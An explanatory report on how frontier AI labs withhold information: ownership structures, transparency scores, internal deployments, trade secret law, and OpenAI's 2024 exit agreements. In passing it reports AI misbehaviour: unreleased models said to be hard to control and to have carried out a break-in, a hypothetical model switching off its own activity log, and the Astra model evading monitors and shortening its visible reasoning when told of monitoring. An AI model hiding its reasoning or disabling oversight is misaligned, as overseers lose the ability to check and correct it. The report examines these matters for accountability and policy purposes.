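# Secrecy, Employee Loyalty and Reputation Management at Frontier AI Labs

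## Why outsiders depend on what AI companies choose to reveal

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A lab's staff are the first to learn what a new model can do and what goes wrong in testing. Outsiders find out later, mostly from what the company chooses to publish or what employees leak.

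### Who owns the labs

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Since October 2025 it has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It has this power even though it owns only about a quarter of the shares, as a scholar of nonprofits explained in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Microsoft holds about 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent or so. OpenAI is still private. It filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta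 resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. But in a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when making decisions about safety and security.

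Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded, is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and Google and Amazon are among its largest shareholders, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports, citing the company's listing documents, that the trustees can only elect and remove directors and cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

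The other labs are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent Alphabet has traded publicly for two decades, and Meta builds its models in-house. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and listed its own shares that June. Musk keeps more than 80 percent of the votes at SpaceX, according to Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026).

The labs differ a good deal in who can overrule whom, but these differences matter less to an outsider who wants to know what a lab's newest model did in testing last week. Although OpenAI's Foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees can press for answers from within, and listed companies must publish accounts and describe their risks to investors, none of these arrangements entitles the public to see the test.

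### What outsiders cannot see

Once a company releases a model, millions of people use it, researchers probe it, journalists write about its failures and rivals analyze it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company gives outsiders none of this information. Outsiders then learn about the model only when the company chooses to tell them.

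Three stages of a model's life are hidden like this. The first is the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the model. An outsider might notice a data center drawing a lot of power, but wouldn't know which model is being trained there or what its makers are training it to do.

Labs publish results from their internal tests, usually in a long document that accompanies a release. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI companies on their openness, found that companies often described their test methods in too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company said enough about how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't rule out that a model scored well because it had already seen the questions.

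Outsiders have the most trouble seeing how labs use their models internally. Labs give their strongest models jobs such as writing code, running experiments and preparing training data for the next model, often with fewer safeguards than the customer version has. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what labs ought to disclose about this use, most of which outsiders generally don't know. The list includes how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. Labs do volunteer some of this information. Anthropic, for instance, chose to disclose that its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model, but outsiders have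 little means of checking that figure.

Regulators are not in a much better position. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell anything. Most of the obligations on AI companies apply when they release a model. As a result, officials can't demand to see what a company has internally unless they already know it exists.

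*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a news report from November 2026, gives some idea of the size of the gap. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult and perhaps impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some of what unreleased models could do was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models had carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

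The proof was published under a name, while much of the detail about the trouble with control came from anonymous sources. That contrast is a little unfair to the companies, whose leaders had said publicly that development was moving too fast. But a general warning is much less informative than a test result, and almost nobody outside can check the anonymous account or the companies' answers to it. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back even when doing so is costly.

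Companies also did not become steadily more open in the years before this. The average score in Wan and colleagues' index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall came from changes in measurement, because in 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Some companies also declined to submit a report, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of them, including Anthropic. Still, OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29, and in some cases companies stopped disclosing information they used to share.

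### Secrecy, loyalty and reputation

Information can stay inside a company for different reasons. Suppose an engineer testing an unreleased model finds that it switches off the log of its own actions in 3 percent of long tasks.

*Secrecy* means the contracts, access rules and security measures that keep information inside a company. Suppose a lab files a result in a restricted folder. One of its engineers would like to show it to university researchers who could check it, but has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. Breaking the agreement could lead to a lawsuit, so the result stays inside the lab.

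*Employee loyalty*, the willingness of staff to keep a concern inside the company, can stop a finding from reaching outsiders even when no contract forbids sharing it. An engineer who is free to talk may stay quiet because friends on the team would take the blame and are already working on a fix. A less careful rival might also benefit from the publicity, and the engineer's shares would probably lose value.

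Finally, suppose the engineer pushes and the company agrees to publish. The company can still practice *reputation management*, which is deliberate work to shape what outsiders believe about it through what it says, withholds or discourages others from saying. It might report the result deep in a technical document as "occasional logging irregularities under artificial conditions, since addressed". Every word of that could be true, but no reader could work out from it that the model had been turning off its own logging.

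The distinction between secrecy, loyalty and reputation management matters because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others. A law that voids an NDA won't persuade an engineer to speak if they don't want to, and a whistleblower hotline won't make an accurate but useless public statement more informative. Real cases also mix them, as when a company makes departing staff sign an exit agreement or risk losing their shares. There are decent reasons for all three, since labs have to guard against thieves and rivals, people who work together need some trust, and any company may argue its own case.

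### Who could use the information

If the engineer's full finding did get out, a regulator could ask for an explanation, order a fix where the law allows, or look for the same fault at other labs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires labs to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. But Kwon and Casper note that officials receive the summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. A lab with the logging problem could easily submit a summary that rates the risk as low.

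Courts have a stronger tool, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents, but someone must first know enough to sue. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in the *UCLA Law Review* in 2019) describes a 2018 case in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accused Facebook of letting employers show job advertisements only to men. The lawyers had trouble identifying people to bring the complaint, because a woman who never saw an advertisement had no way of knowing that she had missed it.

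Business customers could hold off buying, or ask for the fix in writing. Investors could sell, vote, or sue if the company had misled them. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that when Mills's Axios report came out, Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in premarket trading, though share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning.

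Independent researchers could repeat the test to check whether the 3 percent figure is right, which may be the most useful thing anyone on this list could do. Journalists can't force disclosure, but they can reach all the other groups at once. On the day of the Axios story, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act.

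All of these people need information that someone other than the company can vouch for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, described its approach as "trust but verify". It called for more disclosure by companies, whistleblower protections and outside evaluators, so that the public would not have to rely on what developers say about themselves.

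### Is any of this the public's business?

Most company secrets matter little to outsiders. A soft-drink maker's secret recipe mostly affects its owners, staff and customers, who can all stop dealing with the company. AI labs are different because some of the risks they create fall on people who have no dealings with them and so cannot opt out. Charnock and colleagues describe how a model that pursued the wrong goals, or that an attacker had tampered with, could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. According to KSL, Anthropic itself has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people.

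One can still argue that ordinary company law and competition are enough. A catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it, so directors already have strong reason to avoid one. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, and companies that go public must file quarterly and annual reports that they didn't have to file while private. Customers may also reward safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *Fortune* that businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Wan and colleagues offer some evidence for this, finding that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, with IBM scoring 95. Forced disclosure could also do harm. Charnock and colleagues favor more of it, but concede that a lab which revealed a big shift of computing power to internal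 research might push its rivals to speed up.

Directors' duties run mainly to shareholders, which is a problem for the company-law half of this argument. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to own the site, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. The public benefit form is meant to give directors more freedom to consider other interests, and it does, but the board decides how to weigh the public's interest and what to report about it. Shareholders who want more safety than management does can't do much either when founders hold most of the votes.

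Meta, for example, spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A defender of the existing system can fairly say that Meta did end up agreeing to pay a very large sum, but this happened only after years of resistance. Such a delay is tolerable for some kinds of harm, but paying afterward does not help with a catastrophe.

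Competition is limited because buyers can only reward what they can see. A bank choosing between two AI products can compare their reliability, but not how the labs supervise models they don't sell. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies are most opaque. They found the five big members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, clustered in the middle of the ranking, and suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to earn a very good one. The case for leaving disclosure to the market is therefore decent for released products but weak for what happens before release.

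### A scale for judging accountability

People often cite a law, a committee or a published policy as proof that somebody is holding the labs to account. Four steps separate the promise from the result:

1. **On paper.** A statute, contract or company policy provides for the mechanism.
2. **Used.** Someone has invoked it against a particular lab over a particular matter.
3. **Resisted.** The lab has refused, delayed, argued or fought back.
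4. **Consequence.** Something happened that the lab would not otherwise have done or suffered, such as a fine, a rewritten contract, a delayed release or a document it had wanted to keep private.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is one example. In Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), critics of the company's restructuring wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the business, including the power to halt a model's release. This describes the committee's power on paper. The committee would use it by telling OpenAI Group to hold a model back. Executives might resist by arguing that the delay would hand the market to a rival, and the committee's decision would have an effect if the model stayed unreleased anyway.

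A mechanism counts as tested once somebody has used it against a lab, the lab has resisted, and the outcome is clear, even if the mechanism fails. If a state sues a lab, the lab fights, and the judge dismisses the case, the law has been tested and has failed. Resistance is a separate step because a company that agrees to everything asked of it may only be agreeing to things it doesn't mind. If a lab settles on the first day, it has suffered a consequence without resisting, and it is hard to tell whether the law was strong or the settlement was cheap.

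## What AI companies keep secret and which reasons hold up

Labs keep many things from the public, and a good reason for hiding one can be a poor reason for hiding another. They guard a model's *weights* most closely. These are the billions of numbers the model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Labs also protect the *architecture* (how the parts of a model connect) and their training methods, including the data and the amount of computing. They withhold dangerous information too, such as wording that gets a model past its safeguards or software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

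AI companies also keep secrets about test results, incidents in which a model misbehaved, the jobs that models do internally, and how many people and computers they give to safety work. Outsiders who worry about risk mostly ask about these, but the best arguments for secrecy apply much more strongly to the weights, methods and know-how.

### Theft, misuse and commercial advantage

Few people dispute that rival companies and foreign governments want what the labs have built. But to justify withholding a particular fact, a lab must also show that the fact would help a thief, that the thief couldn't soon get it some other way, and that the public would be worse off as a result. Model weights easily meet these conditions, because a stolen copy saves the thief the whole cost of training and lets them strip out the safeguards. Some companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish weights, so they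 evidently think the harm is tolerable for those models. That is harder to say about GPT-6 Astra, which according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Most test results don't meet these conditions, because a spy gains little from knowing that a model lied in 3 percent of trials. Incidents fall in between. A detailed account of how a model broke out of its test environment reveals a weakness that attackers could use until the company fixes it, which may justify delaying publication by some weeks.

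The misuse argument concerns people who would never break into a lab but might read its papers. It holds when publishing something would help a reader do serious harm, the reader couldn't easily find the same help elsewhere, and attackers would gain more than defenders. Instructions for making a virus deadlier meet all three conditions. The case for hiding flaws in a lab's own safeguards is less clear, because defenders need to know about them too. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. This suggests that labs can share such flaws with a few skilled people instead of publishing them or keeping them entirely secret.

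The risk of misuse rarely justifies hiding test results, since a lab can report what a model can do without explaining how to do it. OpenAI's overview reported Astra's hacking ability without giving instructions for an attack.

Commercial advantage is the broadest argument for secrecy, because almost any fact about a company is of some use to a competitor. Its defenders reason that frontier models are very expensive to train, that companies would invest less if rivals could copy the results for free, and that the public would lose more from this than it would gain from knowing. Some add that a careful lab needs to keep its lead, or a careless one will determine how fast the field moves. Outsiders can't easily assess that claim, since every lab considers itself careful and hasn't published the evidence.

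This reasoning works for training methods, which are expensive to develop but easy to copy. It is much weaker for most incidents and safety tests, where disclosure would greatly benefit the public and give rivals little. OpenAI has set commercial advantage aside at least once, when it published internal perplexity figures in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. The disclosure also advertised OpenAI's progress, since its perplexity had fallen from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a model that began solving open mathematics problems.

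Applied to the seven kinds of secret, the arguments come out roughly like this:

| Kind of secret | Theft | Misuse | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Strong | Strong for the most capable models | Strong |
| Architecture and training methods | Strong | Weak, since few people could afford to use them | Strong until rivals work them out |
| Dangerous know-how | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
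| Test results | Weak | Weak, unless they include the method | Moderate before a release, weak after |
| Incidents | Strong until the company fixes the flaw | Strong until the company fixes the flaw | Weak |
| Internal deployments | Moderate for details of safeguards | Weak | Moderate for details of workflow |
| Staffing of safety work | Weak | None | Weak, though recruiters might like to know |

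### Where trade secret law draws the line

Labs often describe what they withhold as trade secrets. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner can sue anyone who steals the information or breaks a duty to keep it confidential. A competitor may still lawfully buy the product and take it apart, or come up with the same idea independently.

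Weights and training recipes meet this definition easily. A failed experiment can meet it too, because a rival who knew about the failure would save the cost of repeating it. A merely embarrassing finding, such as a model switching off its own log, is more doubtful. A lawyer could argue that keeping it quiet is worth money because customers would otherwise leave, but the statute concerns people who could profit from the information themselves. Much the same doubt applies to the number of people on a safety team.

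Even where trade secret law applies, a company may publish its own secrets whenever it likes, because the law gives it a right to sue other people, not a duty to stay silent. So a lab that says it can't discuss something because it is a trade secret often means that it would rather not. The Act also protects an employee who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this exception doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

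The definition does not consider how much other people need the information. Katyal points out that courts have denied criminal defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence used to convict them, although the defendants were not trying to compete with the software's maker.

### Do these reasons explain what labs withhold?

If labs acted on the arguments above, they would hide their training methods and talk fairly freely about the effects of their products. The latest Transparency Index from Wan and colleagues partly tests this. The team drew up 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. It scored companies on their flagship models and followed up with the companies to clarify their practices.

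A company earns a point when it discloses enough to satisfy an indicator, and sometimes for explaining why it can't. One indicator covers what a company pays for licensed data, and a company can earn the point even if it says its contracts forbid disclosure. OpenAI provided no information and scored zero on this indicator, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

Scores varied widely around the overall average of about 40. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks.

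Companies were most secretive about training data and computing, which fits the commercial argument. But they were also very secretive about how people use their models and how this affects the economy, and none of the three arguments explains that well. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM isn't racing to build the strongest model and has less to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI are a fairer comparison because they compete directly. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, plus others that OpenAI didn't, so OpenAI's closest rival had decided it didn't need to keep that additional information secret.

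The trend points the same way. Between 2024 and 2025 Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while Mistral lost 37. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025. Competition grew fiercer for all six, yet AI21 Labs went from 25 to 66 over the same period. (Even AI21 stopped disclosing the computing and energy it used for training.)

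A company that publishes its model weights can still be secretive in other respects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download models but averaged only 30 because they disclose little about how they made those models.

### What labs could say about internal use

The index focuses on flagship models, so it reveals little about models used inside the labs. In a 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues argue that labs should publish a summary of information about these models and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators, under non-disclosure agreements where necessary.

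They suggest a lab could tell the public what kinds of task its internal models do, how they score on a few standard benchmarks, and, in general terms, how they differ from the released models. It could also list prohibited uses and explain how staff report problems. Regulators and evaluators would get details on how the lab divides its computing power, which parts of the training process involve the models, how independently the models work, and which employees have access to them.

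The researchers separate safety methods that shape a model's behavior in training from safeguards that catch a model or user doing something wrong. A lab can usually publish its training methods without harm. Details of the safeguards could show an attacker, or a misaligned model, how to get past them, so labs should share those details through secure channels. Sometimes a lab only needs to delay publication. For example, it might tell auditors immediately which released model an internal one is related to, and tell the public a little later.

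They pick four disclosures as the most useful for the least trouble:

1. what worrying behavior the lab monitors for, and what it plans to do on finding it;
2. how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
3. what safety measures apply to internal models;
4. what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

They propose an update every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changes. They are noncommittal about publishing the share of changes that humans review, because a low figure could alarm people, and suggest it might belong in private reports. But the public has the most reason to know about low figures, and a lab embarrassed by its number could use this advice to withhold it.

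Charnock and colleagues leave the question of exactly what should be public to future work, and expect labs to decide for themselves until then. They also admit that outsiders would struggle to verify a report, and that pressure to publish could discourage a lab from looking too closely at its own practices. They propose confidential reviews to address the last problem. This is sensible as long as someone outside the company decides what eventually becomes public.

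### Limits on what staff may publish

Labs also control what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" work about generative AI. One employee said the company had stopped a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with rivals. A person close to DeepMind replied that the changes spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year.

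Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. It also reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left, complaining in a parting message that his team was in danger of becoming an advocacy arm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems, and a spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research.

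Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and both companies publish a lot. If the accounts are right, the two practices are quite different. The commercial argument supports a six-month embargo, which gives a company a head start and then lets everyone else catch up, but stopping a paper because Gemini compares badly protects only the company's image.

OpenAI has accepted this distinction in writing for some outsiders. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms under which Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, began working inside the company in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. OpenAI's own staff have less protection. The company dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, and two of them said managers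 had objected to their contact with outside safety organizations. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports this along with OpenAI's position that all three had mishandled sensitive information.

### The hard case of Astra's looped layers

Current models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer, and monitoring software can check it for signs of misbehavior. In the week OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used a design that improved its performance but made it reveal less of this reasoning. The design, known as recurrent depth or looped transformers, also makes models cheaper to run, according to Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*.

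A language model passes data through a stack of layers to produce each word, and a looped model repeats some of those layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a depth of eight. In general, a model with *L* layers that runs *b* of them *k* times has a depth of *L* + (*k* − 1)*b*. Greater depth lets a model work out more between one written word and the next, where no monitor can read it.

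Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff called the alarm excessive. Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

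Pachocki has a point, because a lab could reach the same depth by adding ordinary layers, and nobody objected when labs did that. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka likewise notes that looping doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning, and that making a model bigger could also reduce how much it needs to write down.

OpenAI was also fairly candid about the result. Its overview stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the company also reported that merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. But the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention the architecture, so readers couldn't tell whether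 the next model was likely to be much harder to monitor.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops, and OpenAI had set it low for now but could easily turn it up later.

OpenAI could disclose much more without revealing the design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that labs report *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest run of computation a model can do without putting its reasoning into readable text. Reporting this figure would not reveal the exact design, because a depth of 240 layers could come from 240 separate layers, 120 that run twice or 60 that run four times. Redwood Research suggests expressing it as a multiple of the depth of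 a model whose weights are public. Pachocki's comparison was less helpful because OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has.

Depth alone may mislead, however. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post, describes tests of several OpenAI models answering without written reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle tasks about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, a much bigger gap than a twofold difference in depth would suggest. The loops may not be responsible, since Astra may simply be a better model, but overseers mainly need to know how much a model can work out unseen, whatever the cause. Labs could publish such scores for unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, while revealing almost nothing about how they built the models.

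The question about the dial is harder, because even a yes or no would give rivals some information. Many critics feared most that other labs would copy the technique and take it further, and announcing that looping is worthwhile could encourage them. That is a better objection to answering than lost profit. But academics have studied looped models since 2023, and The Information had already reported that OpenAI was using one. Rivals still didn't know which layers to repeat, how often, or how to train the result at full scale. OpenAI can keep those details secret and still say whether it could substantially increase Astra's depth without much retraining.

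It could also publish a policy on which designs it considers risky, what evidence would reassure it, and how it would trade performance against monitoring, as Redwood Research proposes. It could send more sensitive evidence to the European Union's AI Office. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking labs to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models, and that the EU's code of practice turns this into a filing to that office. Pachocki has promised more details of Astra's architecture.

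Checking such a report needn't expose the design either. Redwood Research thinks an outside evaluator could verify a lab's depth figures by interviewing employees, as long as staff can also go to the evaluator on their own if the figures are wrong.

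## Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements

An evaluator who interviews a lab's staff learns only what they feel free to say. People who join a lab usually sign a contract that limits what they may reveal about it, and some sign another when they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contract barred former staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from disclosing that they had agreed to this.

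### What each clause forbids

These contracts combine promises that do different things. Suppose the engineer whose model switched off its own log has since left the lab.

An NDA restricts the information an engineer can share, even if the engineer doesn't criticize the lab. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement*, for example, protects information that the company identifies as confidential or that a contractor should reasonably recognize as confidential. It excludes publicly available information and anything the contractor already knew or developed independently. Under terms like these, an engineer could still criticize the lab's published safety report.

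A non-disparagement clause typically stops people from saying or writing anything negative about the company, as Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren't gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) explains. The restriction applies wherever the facts come from, so an engineer bound by such a clause couldn't criticize a report the company had published, even by quoting it accurately.

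Some agreements also contain a concealment clause, which bars signers from disclosing the agreement itself. Outsiders then can't tell a former employee who has no complaints from one who isn't allowed to voice them.

| What the engineer wants to say | NDA | Non-disparagement clause | Concealment clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model switched off its log in 3 percent of long tasks" | Forbids it | Probably forbids it | Allows it |
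| "The lab's published safety report is misleading" | Allows it, if the argument uses only public facts | Forbids it | Allows it |
| "I have promised not to criticize the lab" | Usually allows it | Usually allows it | Forbids it |

Two other common contract terms don't restrict what people can say. A non-compete stops them from working for a rival for some period, though California, where most of the labs are based, generally refuses to enforce one against an employee. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. But arbitration hearings are usually closed, so a dispute that would have put documents into a public court file may leave no public record.

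### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

The journalist Kelsey Piper published many of OpenAI's exit documents in Vox in May 2024. The process ran roughly like this:

1. Staff earned part of their pay as units in a holding company. Under its incorporation documents, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed in April 2023, a departing employee's vested units would vanish unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is a promise not to sue.
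2. On leaving, the employee received a letter repeating this condition. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and the head of human resources had signed it.
3. The release contained much more than a promise not to sue. The employee also agreed never to disparage OpenAI, to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and to pay for any damage that a breach caused the company. In return, they kept the equity they had already earned.
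4. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week, and told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".
5. One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel the units and wrote that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers, the organized sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares.

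Because OpenAI was private, former staff had almost no way to turn their units into money except through sales it controlled. OpenAI could exclude someone from every sale and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The incorporation documents gave it complete discretion over who could sell, and also let it cut the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero.

OpenAI's non-disparagement terms predated its threat to departing employees' equity. Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, the year OpenAI added its for-profit arm. Some people who left earlier, when they had no equity to lose, had also signed non-disparagement terms, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote.

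The agreement's scope is disputed. Scholl and the co-author read a clause against "interfering" with OpenAI's relationships as a ban on anything that might hurt its business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing those relationships, and the post now includes a note that he may be right. On any reading, the agreement banned derogatory statements to any third party made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".

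### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance, focusing on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. On May 11 he wrote on LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was probably about 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns. News outlets estimated the equity's value at $1.7 million to $2 million, and Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the higher figure.

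Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticize the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. Refusing the exit agreement preserved that ability, but he pointed out that he still wasn't completely free to speak, because he remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

Piper's first story appeared on May 17. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, by Piper's later account, and Altman apologized publicly the next day. OpenAI then told former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo kept the units he had been prepared to lose.

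The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which was why nobody outside knew. That is probably a little too strong, since Scholl's post lists three other former employees who were not bound, either because they hadn't signed or because OpenAI never offered them the agreement. None of them had made the terms public, though.

### The apology and what nobody could check

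Altman wrote that the provision should never have been in any document, that OpenAI had never used it, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted.

Altman signed the incorporation documents, but that doesn't prove he knew about the clauses, because chief executives sometimes sign papers without reading all of them. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge and received no direct answer. Whatever the executives knew in 2023, it is harder to excuse the company for still handing out the agreement after it had noticed the problem. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it noticed the problem in February and began updating its documents in April, yet Piper showed exit papers dated April 29 that still had the old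 language.

On May 22, within a week of the first story, OpenAI went further than Altman had. It said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. This was a substantial concession, but outsiders could not confirm its extent.

It was unclear how many people OpenAI had released from non-disparagement agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was "a majority" of past employees. Scholl and a co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found five who had publicly reported being released. AIWI was still citing five in 2026, apparently from the same post, so that figure is a poor guide to how many people have been released by now.

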